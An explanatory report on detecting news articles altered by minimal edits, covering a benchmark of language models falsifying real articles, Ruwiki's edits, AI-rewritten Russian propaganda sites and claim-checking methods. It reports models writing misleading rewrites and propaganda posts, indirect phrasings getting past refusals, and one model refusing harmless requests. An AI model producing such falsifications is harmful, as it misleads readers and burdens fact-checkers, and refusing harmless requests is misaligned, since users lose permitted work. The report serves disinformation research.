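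In an example from the paper's appendix, Grok wrote an article about the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision of March 2024. All nine people, institutions and contact details that the agent checked were real, but it could support only one of five claims. The article reported 151,000 new jobs for February, when the official figure at the time was 275,000. It also said that the decision was unanimous and later that the vote was 9 to 1.

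According to the paper, rewriting raises both source credibility and journalistic appearance, but its table supports the claim about credibility better. Rewrites scored higher than fabrications on source credibility with six of the seven methods, but on journalistic appearance with only four. Journalistic appearance rose most with the two methods that asked for a single changed fact. With one method that left only 24.9% of claims supported, rewrites scored lower than fabrications on both measures. Rewriting seems to raise these scores mainly when it leaves most of the source article unchanged.

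This is still an inference from comparing rewrites with fabrications. The paper doesn't give scores for the source articles, so it is unclear whether rewriting made them look less credible.

### How far to trust the scores

The language model GPT-5.2 assigned the scores, which measure appearance. To calibrate it, two of the researchers rated 100 articles by hand. They used half to improve the model's instructions and the other half to test it. Agreement between the model and the two researchers was acceptable on every score and highest on source credibility. A fact-checker from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reviewed the human ratings.

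Scores from two extra judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1, matched the human ratings somewhat less closely. Claude tended to score the checking cost low for policy and science rewrites that needed a specialist, and Gemini did so when an article's sources were public. The researchers added notes to correct these tendencies. Still, the expected checking cost, one of the scores that separates rewrites from fabrications, seems to depend on the choice of judge.

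It is also unclear whether rewrites are cheaper to check, since the paper doesn't report the agent's actual costs for the two tasks separately.

The study combines the five scores and the share of successful attempts into one number meant to show how much checking capacity a method could use up. The revision method's rewrites scored 45.7 on this measure, slightly lower than its fabrications at 47.4. But the formula multiplies the average score by both the share of valid outputs and the share of unrefused ones, and these overlap. When both shares were 78.3% for DeepSeek, the formula multiplied its average score by 0.783 twice.

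The formula also assumes that an article that looks credible is a higher priority for checking. A busy screener might instead skip the article for that reason.

### Why a mostly true article is hard to check

In the revision method's rewrites, 76.2% of claims were supported, about 20 percentage points lower than in the source articles. Most of the claims a checker looks up in such a text will be right.

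If an article makes 15 claims and one is false, someone who checks three at random has an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong. They would have to check 14 to have at least a 90% chance of finding the false one. By contrast, only 9.5% of claims in the second method's fabrications were supported. If claims are independent, three random ones would all be supported in fewer than one article in a thousand.

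Other detectors also depend on finding errors. When Gemini 3 Flash recognised fake articles in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, its explanations mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong entities.

Checking every claim can also raise false alarms about genuine articles. The agent supported about 96.6% of the claims in the source articles. If its failures were independent, about 40% of genuine articles with 15 claims would contain at least one that it could not support. A single unsupported claim is therefore weak evidence that someone has altered an article.

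The models were instructed to change only one fact per article, but a drop of 20 points means that two to four of an article's 10 to 20 claims lost their support. One false fact can affect several claims, for example if it also appears in the headline. The models may also have introduced errors while fitting the article to the required length.

Qwen accounts for some of the drop. It produced only 13 usable rewrites with this method, and 8.5% of their claims were supported. Without Qwen, the method's average would be about 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini followed the task most closely, and their rewrites lost about 11 points, or one or two claims per article.

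The larger loss of real entities, 34 points, probably comes partly from the required source and contact fields. In the fabrication task, only 2% to 6% of the contact details each model supplied were real. Invented contacts make a rewrite easier to expose, but someone who edits a published article to deceive can keep the original ones.

Huang and colleagues write that another method degraded the source articles least, so a checker would need the source to notice the manipulation. Their table supports that ranking for named entities, where the method lost 27.9 points, but not for claims, where it lost 17.4 points and the second one-fact method lost 13.6.

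The paper also doesn't report how often the agent rejected the specific claim each model had falsified, which would be the most useful result for detecting small edits. The researchers could have counted this, because each model had to state which fact it had changed. They report only the share of all claims that the agent supported. That share could fall by 20 points because the agent found the planted falsehood, or because it failed to find evidence for some true statements.

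The agent searches only the public web and cannot consult experts or private records. The study also assumes that nobody has tampered with the search results. The study's topics were among the most widely reported of their time, so independent accounts should have been easier to find than they would be for local news.

### Which requests the models refused

When asked directly for a misleading rewrite, models failed to refuse in 15% of attempts. For the other six ways of asking, the average rate ranged from 47% to 98%. The table shows the results for each model, and each cell in the first two columns is based on 60 attempts.

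| Model | Direct request unrefused (%) | Revision method unrefused (%) | Claims supported in revision method's rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3 | 86.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 5.0 | 21.7 | 8.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.7 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28.3 | 76.7 | 78.5 |

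So the same model could refuse every direct request but accept most others. Models also refused direct requests to fabricate less often than requests to rewrite, and did not refuse 32% of fabrication attempts. Grok did not refuse 62% of fabrication requests and 7% of rewrite requests.

These figures are less reliable than they look because the study's measure of refusal gives odd results. The revision method's fabrication task didn't require writing anything false, so models had little reason to refuse it. They returned a valid article in 99.3% of attempts, yet only 70.2% counted as unrefused. The measure must be counting something besides plain refusals, so it may also understate how often models complied with the rewriting task.

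It can also overstate compliance. With one other method, GPT-5.4 was counted as not refusing in 95% of attempts, but the agent found every claim in its rewrites supported, so the model had apparently produced articles without making them false. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they reviewed 480 articles that models had written for their test. The models refused in seven cases, disclosed that the article was fictional in another seven, and corrected the false statement they were supposed to support in 17.

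Researchers have tested newer models on related requests, though not on edits to real articles. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. They left out claims that an automatic fact-check had rated true, but some of the rest were misleading or unverifiable rather than false. The researchers did not tell the models where the claims came from.

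A model complied if its response kept the claim's harmful content or made it worse. Compliance was 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.2% for Claude Opus 5, 44.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 63.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral. Newer models were not always more cautious, since Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, complied only about 3% of the time.

Models also differed in how they handled the claims. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never exaggerated the claim. In 35.4% of responses, it removed most of the harmful content. The three Ministral models added invented details or otherwise made the claim worse in more than 60% of responses.

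Caution also reduced compliance with harmless requests. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, Opus 5 complied only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's record can also differ greatly between settings. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) counted how often ten models explicitly refused to write a post supporting a false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 times, Opus 5 refused three times, and the other eight never refused. State propaganda may be easier to recognise than other falsehoods. Counting only explicit refusals also misses posts that weaken the claim.

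Refusals can offer only limited protection against the smallest edits. An editor correcting a mistake might ask a model to change a bridge's opening date from 1931 to 1951, and a model without the correct date cannot distinguish that correction from a falsification. A deceiver can also make such a change by hand.

### What writing and checking cost

On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. These averages cover both tasks and all seven methods. For the revision method alone, the averages were 1.14 cents to generate and 16.86 cents to check.

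Web searches made up almost two thirds of the checking cost. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, the rate for the smallest paid plan from the company SerpApi. SerpApi's *Simple Pricing* also lists a plan with 30,000 searches for $275, or about 0.9 cents each. But the agent used Claude's search tool, which costs 1 cent per search according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. The last column below shows the ratios recalculated at that price.

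| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Reported ratio | Ratio with 1-cent searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 | 88 |
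| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 | 102 |
| All | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 | 7.6 |

At the lower search price, an average check costs about 11 cents, and checking still costs more than writing in every row.

The ratios differ so much mostly because writing costs do. Checking costs varied by less than half between the cheapest and most expensive models, while writing costs varied more than thirtyfold. The ratio of 169 is mainly due to Grok's low price, since its articles cost only slightly more than average to check. A cheaper checking model would also narrow the gap between checking and writing costs.

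The writing costs exclude failed attempts. If a third of attempts fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the average cost per usable article rises from 1.45 to about 2.2 cents. The increase would be much larger for direct rewrite requests, where 85% of attempts failed.

Other estimates of checking costs are similar. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports about 1 cent per claim for its own system and 3 cents for GPT-4o with web search. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims with images, GPT-5.1 cost 1.3 cents per claim, excluding search. *Look It Up* (2025) found that searching added around 1 cent per question. At 1 to 3 cents per claim, an article with 15 claims would cost 15 to 45 cents to check.

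The agent in *VEX-Bench* may have searched too little. At those prices, its search bill covers fewer than five searches per article, although it had 10 to 20 claims and a list of names to check. One search can settle several claims, but a more thorough check would cost more.

### Errors, people and budgets

A cheap check is of limited use if it is often wrong. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) tested whether guidance based on human experts' skills improves fact-checking agents that search the open web. The guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.5% to 60.1% and that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, from 56.4% to 62.9%. Stronger models would probably do better, but a news organisation would still want a person to review the result before accusing anyone of publishing a falsehood. That person's time could easily cost more than the agent's 18 cents.

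For 1,000 articles a day, the automatic part of checking alone would cost about $65,000 a year at the study's average, or $40,000 if each search cost 1 cent. Writing that many articles with Grok would cost less than $500 a year.

In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), 14.2% of 141 fact-checking organisations had a 2025 budget of $20,000 or less, and another 22.7% had between $20,001 and $100,000. According to IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. PressOne.PH's news report on the survey, *State of the Fact-Checkers*, adds that 38.3% cut staff in 2025, up from 14.9% a year earlier. The share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%.

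The cost ratio exaggerates the burden on fact-checkers in some ways. A deceiver also has to get people to read the articles, which usually costs more than generating them. Fact-checkers can ignore articles that nobody reads, and one published check can serve everyone who sees the same claim.

The agent was also instructed not to give the source article more weight than other evidence. A checker who found the published original in a search or two could have just one changed fact to investigate, instead of 10 to 20 claims.

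## Altered articles in a Russian copy of Wikipedia and on AI-written news sites

Ruwiki, a Russian online encyclopedia, began in 2023 as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, and its editors then changed many articles to conform to Russian law. Wikipedia's original versions are still public, so researchers could compare the two sites page by page.

Many of Ruwiki's edits are about as small as those in the experiments, but there is no evidence that a language model made them. Propaganda sites do use language models to rewrite other outlets' news, but the models rewrite whole articles. So neither case shows a model making minimal edits in practice.

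### Comparing 1.9 million articles

Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the Wikimedia organisation in Russia, founded Ruwiki. Unlike Wikipedia, it lets only a limited group of approved editors change articles, according to Victoria (2025), in *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors*, an opinion piece in Wikipedia's in-house newspaper.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,925,452 articles, using data from May to September 2023. A fork is a copy that people develop separately from the original.

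To separate Ruwiki's edits from changes that Wikipedia's volunteers had made since the split, the researchers used the number that the software behind both sites gives each saved version. If Ruwiki's latest version of an article also appeared in Wikipedia's history, Ruwiki's editors had changed nothing. Otherwise, the researchers compared Ruwiki's latest version with the last version that the sites had in common.

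They found that Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75%. About 18,500 of these had changes to the text itself, and the rest differed only in things like formatting, references, tags and images. Another 0.92% of articles were unavailable on Ruwiki, and the remaining 97.33% were exact copies. The study left out articles that Ruwiki's editors had written from scratch.

Articles with altered text made up 0.96% of the total but received about 9.6% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. If Ruwiki's readers chose articles in the same proportions, about one visit in ten would be to one of these articles. The edits were concentrated by subject. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

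### Edits of a few words

The examples that Trokhymovych and colleagues give, translated from Russian, include three short edits:

- Wikipedia placed Zburevsky Kut, a lake in the Dnipro delta, in "Kherson region, Ukraine". Ruwiki placed it in the "Kherson region of Russia".
- Wikipedia stated that Vladimir Samokish was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki kept the sanctions but left out the invasion.
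- Wikipedia stated that the television show *Svoya igra* was on "Sundays at 15:00". Ruwiki changed "Sundays" to "weekends".

The lake edit is the closest to what this report calls a minimal-edit revision. It adds a claim that contradicts the lake's internationally recognised status and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The sanctions edit hides information without stating anything false, as does the deletion of the year from the bridge passage. The television edit looks like a routine update, but it changes about as many words as the lake edit, so a program that measured only the size of edits could not tell which of the two mattered.

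Journalists have found similar changes. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that an article about the film *Navalny* called the opposition leader Alexei Navalny a "blogger" where Wikipedia had "politician". Meduza's *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025) reports that Ruwiki seems to have removed the sentence "Transgender identity is not a disease or a disorder" from a largely copied article on transgender people.

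Trokhymovych and colleagues do not report how long a typical edit was, but Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026) give some idea in *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*. They took the 13,048 war-related articles from the same data and had 92,629 sentences left after removing duplicates. That is about seven per article, apparently counting the old and new versions of a sentence separately. A few very heavy rewrites among many small edits could have raised this average, and it doesn't show what share of each article changed.

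Their analysis found that "invasion", "war" and "aggression" were among the words that best distinguished Wikipedia from Ruwiki, whose editors deleted them more often than they replaced them. The replacements were often vaguer terms, such as "conflict" or "special military operation". The editors also sometimes changed "annexation" to "entry" into Russia. Deleting one word turned the "Autonomous Republic of Crimea", the peninsula's official name in Ukraine, into the "Republic of Crimea", its name under Russian rule.

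Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb suggest that readers may not notice such edits because an encyclopedia seems objective. Someone who looks up a village might read that it is in "Russia" without realising that Russia has occupied it. They did not test this on readers.

Ruwiki's editors sometimes changed the references too. They most often added links to the Russian government and the administrations of occupied areas, and the sites they most often removed included those of the Ukrainian government. An altered article may therefore cite sources that support its changes, unlike an article in which someone changed only one number.

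### Separating political edits from routine ones

Trokhymovych and colleagues first sorted the text edits in each article into inserted, deleted and changed sentences. If a deleted sentence and an inserted one were more than 60% similar, compared letter by letter, they counted the pair as one changed sentence. This let them see, for example, that a country's name had changed, instead of recording a deletion and an insertion.

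The researchers then combined these differences with changes to categories, tags and templates, which covered 30,599 of the changed articles. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarised each article's changes in at most 40 words. Another program turned the summaries into lists of numbers representing their meaning and sorted them into eight groups. GPT-4o-mini named each group based on 20 of its summaries.

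After the first grouping, GPT-4o-mini judged that 78.1% of the summaries fitted their group's name and description, but only 1.6% did in the group it had called "LGBT Rights and History". The researchers then had the model reassign the summaries that didn't fit, with "other" as an option, after which 92% fitted.

| Group | Share of articles | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | 24.2% | Assigns occupied Ukrainian places to Russia |
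| Metadata | 18.2% | Updates templates or removes old references |
| Cultural metadata | 11.8% | Adds labels, such as an 18+ tag |
| Wording about the war | 11.2% | Removes terms such as "invasion" |
| Editing warnings | 10.4% | Removes a notice asking editors to be careful |
| Sanctions | 8.2% | Removes the connection to the war |
| Medicines | 5.3% | Adds a tag about Russian legislation |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% | Changes material about LGBT people |
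| Other | 10.2% | Fits none of the groups |

The groups for territory, wording and sanctions make up 43.7% of the sorted articles, or about 0.7% of all the articles compared. This is less than half, although the paper calls it a majority of the changes. Much of the rest looks routine. For example, the warnings and medicines groups consist mainly of automated changes outside the text.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, named the groups and judged the fit, so an error in a summary could go unnoticed at every later step. The edits were also grouped by subject, not by whether they made an article false. Some edits in the territory group may be correct updates, and a distortion on an unusual subject could have ended up under "other".

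### Ruwiki after twenty months

The differences later grew. In *The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda*, Zhuravskaya, Matter and colleagues (2026) compared the sites twenty months after the split and found at least some change in 27% of articles. Editors had deleted only 0.14% of articles and heavily edited 2.8%, so about nine in ten of the changed articles were not heavily edited.

The rise from 1.75% to 27% includes ordinary updates that accumulated over twenty months, and the two studies may have counted changes differently, so political editing did not necessarily become fifteen times as common. Zhuravskaya and colleagues used changes within Wikipedia as a benchmark to account for ordinary updates. They conclude that Ruwiki's editors prefer reframing an article to deleting it, since a missing article leaves a reader's question unanswered.

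The edits affect politics and other subjects such as family life, law and psychology. They moved articles on modern history closer to the official Russian school textbooks. Rewriting sensitive topics made articles harder to read, which might help a style-based detector find them, but a single changed word would barely affect readability.

Ruwiki's influence on readers is probably still limited. Victoria reports that people searched for "RuWiki" 35,336 times in a month on the Russian search engine Yandex, compared with over 5.5 million searches for "Wikipedia". But searches for a name are only a rough measure of use, and Ruwiki could also reach people through language models. According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, its founder has announced plans to use its articles to train them.

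### No sign that a model made the edits

None of this research provides evidence that a language model made Ruwiki's edits. Trokhymovych and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in their study to sort edits. Ruwiki has a language model, YandexGPT, but Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) describes it as a search assistant that answers questions from existing articles. Ruwiki added it in October 2024, more than a year after the 2023 data.

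The editing times suggest paid staff. In August 2023, 53% of Ruwiki's edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC (11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow), compared with 40% of edits on Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the difference may arise because Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones. But Zhuravskaya and colleagues also found that the editing looked professional, and The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia* describes an analysis in which the Russian news outlet Mediazona reached the same conclusion.

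A basic program probably made some of the edits, since Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb found the same sentences about local government repeated across many village articles. An AI model could also have helped with later edits without leaving visible traces, but this is only a possibility.

Grokipedia, Elon Musk's rival to Wikipedia, is written by a language model. Some of its articles are copies of Wikipedia articles, while others differ greatly. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports an average similarity to the Wikipedia version of 0.73 for articles on controversial topics and 0.82 for the rest. These averages suggest much more rewriting than a changed word or sentence.

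### A propaganda site before and after GPT-3

DC Weekly was a website that posed as a US news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The rest of its articles mainly served to make the site look real.

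Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing US site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Often the only edit was to replace the original outlet's name with its own.

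After that date, the articles had new wording, and searches for passages from them found no matches. But many still had the same facts, people, quotations and images as a report that another outlet had published that day. One article, evidently based on a Fox News report, included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Other leftover notes described the requested slant, such as favouring Donald Trump and portraying Joe Biden negatively.

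DC Weekly therefore published near-verbatim copies before the change and complete rewrites after it. The edits to the copies were very small, but replacing an outlet's name did not add a falsehood about the news. The rewrites kept many of the source's facts but changed the wording throughout.

The site published 2.4 times as many articles per day after it began using GPT-3. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier period before that drop, which makes the estimate more conservative. Other things may have changed at the site at the same time. The operators also used a model to score news stories for importance, so some of the increase may have come from choosing stories faster.

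The site also began to cover a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues measured how evenly each article's text was spread across 28 automatically identified topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they describe it as almost double. The site also switched its sources to Fox News and various Russian state media, so the increase can't be credited entirely to the model's writing. Wack and colleagues suggest that the model made this switch possible, since it could add the desired slant to more neutral reports and translate Russian ones.

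To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 US adults. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and participants rated the site's credibility almost the same in both periods.

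So the site published more without any clear loss of persuasiveness. We cannot tell from the survey how rewriting affected an article's persuasiveness, because participants did not compare originals with their rewrites. The two sets differed in their sources, events and claims, and each had only ten articles, so a few unusually convincing ones could affect the result. The survey also provides little evidence about minimal edits, because neither set contained articles with one altered fact.

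### The checklist at the top of an article

Later Russian sites made similar mistakes. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news media, and compared them with 2,385 human-written articles from 12 French news sources. The 84 websites belonged to CopyCop, a network that Recorded Future had already described as using AI to copy and slant mainstream news, in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024).

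A checklist was printed above an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The model had listed ten instructions and described how it had followed each one. It had to extract the source article, rewrite it in French, make it different while keeping its essence and characters, and remove references to other media. It also had to condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, praise Vladimir Putin, and discuss France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The last instruction was to avoid writing about anyone the source did not mention.

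The model's output included a note that it had significantly altered the language and framing "without directly copying original phrasing or structure". In this case, at least, the operators wanted almost the opposite of a minimal edit. The published article surrounded the Maxwell story with opinion and praised Putin's "strong national strategy".

Many of the articles probably followed the same instructions, although one checklist cannot prove that all of them did. Icard and colleagues used a language model to search for leftover instructions and similar traces, and it flagged 238 articles on 50 of the sites. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task. Another 81, mostly on one site, contained text in which the model took on a role, such as an expert with 30 years of experience.

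The remaining 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence. One example, an invitation to subscribe to new posts, could have come from the website's template. Nobody checked the search against labelled examples, so these counts are approximate.

The articles' style also matched the checklist. About 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the human-written articles. The campaign's articles were also more negative and more opinionated. In *VEX-Bench*, by contrast, rewrites seemed credible because they kept the source article's institutions and quotations. CopyCop's rewriting probably removed some of that credibility, although its source articles may also have contained fewer quotations than the French newspapers used for comparison.

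After removing exact duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the human-written articles. This shows that the campaign recycled its own material. The study did not compare the articles with their sources, so it does not show how much wording the campaign kept from the outlets it copied.

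Finally, the researchers tried to identify the model behind the articles. Their method has a candidate model rewrite a text and measures how much it changes, on the theory that models make fewer changes to machine-written text than to human writing. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* had pointed to versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network probably ran on its own servers. All three Llama 3 models that the researchers tested changed the campaign's articles less than the human-written ones. But so did two models based on Mistral, one of which showed the largest difference, so the results are consistent with Llama 3 but don't single it out.

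Recorded Future also describes these versions as uncensored. If so, the refusal rates of commercial models in *VEX-Bench* have little bearing on what this network could produce.

### How common minimal edits are in practice

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of news articles altered by small edits. The best figures are for Ruwiki, where researchers could compare almost every article with its original. But Ruwiki is an encyclopedia with state-aligned editors, so its figures are a poor guide to how often others use small edits to deceive.

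Counts of other kinds of deception are easier to find. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* tracks false reports that carry the names of real news outlets. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) gives NewsGuard's total as at least 906 between March 2023 and September 2026, including 82 under Euronews's name. The operators typically put a new smear under a real outlet's logo, sometimes with a reporter's cloned voice. The outlet can expose these fabrications by stating that it never published them.

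A real article from the outlet with one number changed is harder to expose. A reader who notices the number may take it for an ordinary newspaper error. If a fact-checker corrects it, the record may list only the false claim and not mention that someone altered a true article. If nobody notices, the case is never counted. Even the false claims about the Warsaw camp, which were much more visible, remained for fifteen years.

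Suppose, for illustration, that deceivers publish 1,000 fabrications and 1,000 minimal-edit revisions, and investigators discover 30% of the fabrications but only 1% of the revisions. Investigators would then know of 300 fabrications and 10 revisions, so revisions would make up about 3% of the known false articles, even though they were half of those published.

The clues that exposed the AI-written sites also depend on the number of articles. The search by Icard and colleagues flagged about 9% of the articles, but 60% of the sites had at least one flagged article, which was enough to expose the campaign's methods. If each article had an independent 9% chance of containing a trace, a site with 25 articles, the median in their collection, would have a 91% chance of containing at least one. The actual share was lower because the traces were clustered. Someone who alters a single article by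 hand leaves no leaked instructions or series of similar texts.

However, undercounting does not prove that minimal edits are common. Someone who wants to accuse a president of buying yachts will rarely find a true article that needs only one word changed. An almost exact copy is also easy to match to its original, which may be one reason CopyCop's operators asked for new wording in their instructions. Known operations have relied mainly on fabrication and complete rewrites, but undetected ones may differ.

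Internal records could give a less biased picture, because they can show what an operation produced even if no outsider noticed it. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that a hack of systems belonging to John Mark Dougan, an American who spreads disinformation for Russia, revealed his funders and the extent of his work.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style sites meant to influence people and chatbots. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the agency created at least three such sites, which their hosting provider later blocked. A plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages, with staff editing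 hundreds of them each month. The German site would resemble Ruwiki in form, but the plan doesn't show whether anyone carried it out or how small the edits would have been.

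## Finding the false words inside a mostly true article

Researchers could locate Ruwiki's edits because Wikipedia's versions are public. A fact-checker who has only the altered article must examine its statements one at a time. An automatic system splits the article into claims and judges each one against evidence. It may also have to choose which claims to check and mark the exact words that are wrong.

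### Checking the bridge passage

Suppose a system receives the invented bridge passage with the opening year changed from 1931 to 1951. It can search a map, a history of the town and the council's website. It might get these results:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Street bridge crosses the River Lenn | Map | Supported |
| It is beside the old grain market | Map | Supported |
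| The town opened it in 1951 | Town history, which gives 1931 | Refuted |
| Two winters of flooding carried away the ferry landing | Town history | Supported |
| The bridge opened after the flooding | Town history | Supported |
| It has three arches | Town history | Supported |
| The stone came from a quarry six miles upstream | None | Not enough information |
| About 4,000 people cross it on a working day | None | Not enough information |
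| Cyclists may ride across it | Council website | Supported |

The claim that the town opened "it" in 1951 doesn't name the bridge, so the system has to add the name before searching. A query containing "1951" may favour documents that mention that year for some other reason, so the system can instead search for "When did the Harrow Street bridge open?" Once it has the town history, it can compare the two years and mark "1951" as the false span.

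If the system can't check everything, dates, numbers and names are sensible priorities because a deceiver can falsify one by changing a single word. But if it skips a bridge's opening year, no later step can catch an edit to it. *ContextClaim* (2026) examines how models decide whether a claim is checkable when they receive background from Wikipedia. Of the checkable claims the models missed, 18% had background about the wrong aspect of the subject, and another 18% had none. Either problem could easily arise with a little-known bridge.

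### Why one verdict per article fails

A common way to score a text is to measure the share of its claims that the evidence supports. If an article makes 30 claims and one is false, a perfect checker would find 96.7% of them supported. A genuine article with 30 claims, two of which nobody can confirm, would score lower.

The alternative is to flag an article if the checker rejects any of its claims. But even a small error rate per claim then adds up. If a checker wrongly rejects a share e of true claims, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a wholly true article with n claims is

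1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5% and 30 claims, this is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

| Claims in the article | False alarms at 5% error per claim | False alarms at 1% error per claim | Error per claim needed to keep false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.51% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 0.17% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 0.09% |

For a 30-claim article, the checker can wrongly reject at most about one true claim in 585. The agent in *VEX-Bench* failed to support about 3.4% of the claims in genuine articles, 20 times that limit. A system that flagged only contradicted claims and ignored those without evidence would raise fewer false alarms.

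In practice, a checker's errors are not fully independent, because one outdated document can make it reject several true claims in the same article. Fewer articles would then have false alarms than the table suggests, but the affected articles would tend to have several each.

Counting the rejected claims doesn't help much either. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and catches the false claim 80% of the time. It would reject an average of 2.25 claims in an altered 30-claim article and 1.5 in a genuine one. Ranking articles by that count gives an AUROC of about 67%. The list of rejected claims is more useful, because a person could review two or three statements instead of 30, but only if the system reports which claims it rejected and why.

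### What an article loses when a system splits it

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. A system might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If it then found that he opposed regulating AI, it could reject a claim that was not in the original sentence.

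To measure how often missing context matters, the researchers compared each extracted claim with a version that included as much of that context as possible. They searched for evidence on both versions and checked whether the verdicts agreed. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Some of these differences may come from the search, since the two versions can retrieve different documents. Even if only a small share led to false alarms, the error rate would be far above 0.17%.

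A false detail can also be lost when claims are extracted from the text, before anything is checked. Metropolitansky and Larson divided sentences into pieces of information and counted how many of the checkable pieces ended up in the extracted claims. Their method, Claimify, kept 87.6%, while an earlier method, VeriScore, kept 56.1%. If a deceiver changed a random checkable detail, Claimify would lose it about one time in eight. Another method, DnD, kept 92.2%, but 11% of its claims did not follow from the text. These figures come from answers written by Microsoft's Copilot, so they might differ for news articles.

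Claimify first removes opinions and other uncheckable material, then looks for ambiguous wording, and then splits the sentence. If it can't resolve an ambiguity from the surrounding text, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking a misreading, but a false number in that sentence would go unchecked.

Several newer methods try to split a text without losing context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds a step that identifies the relationships in a sentence before splitting it, which might preserve the fact that the bridge opened after the flooding. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) leaves the small claims as they are but compares the retrieved evidence with the full claim again.

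*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a claim's core from its conditions. Its example is the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Without the year and the exclusion, a checker could easily compare the figure with the wrong one. TriQua stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as the core and attaches the year and the exclusion to it. A model then checks the whole claim and reports which part is wrong.

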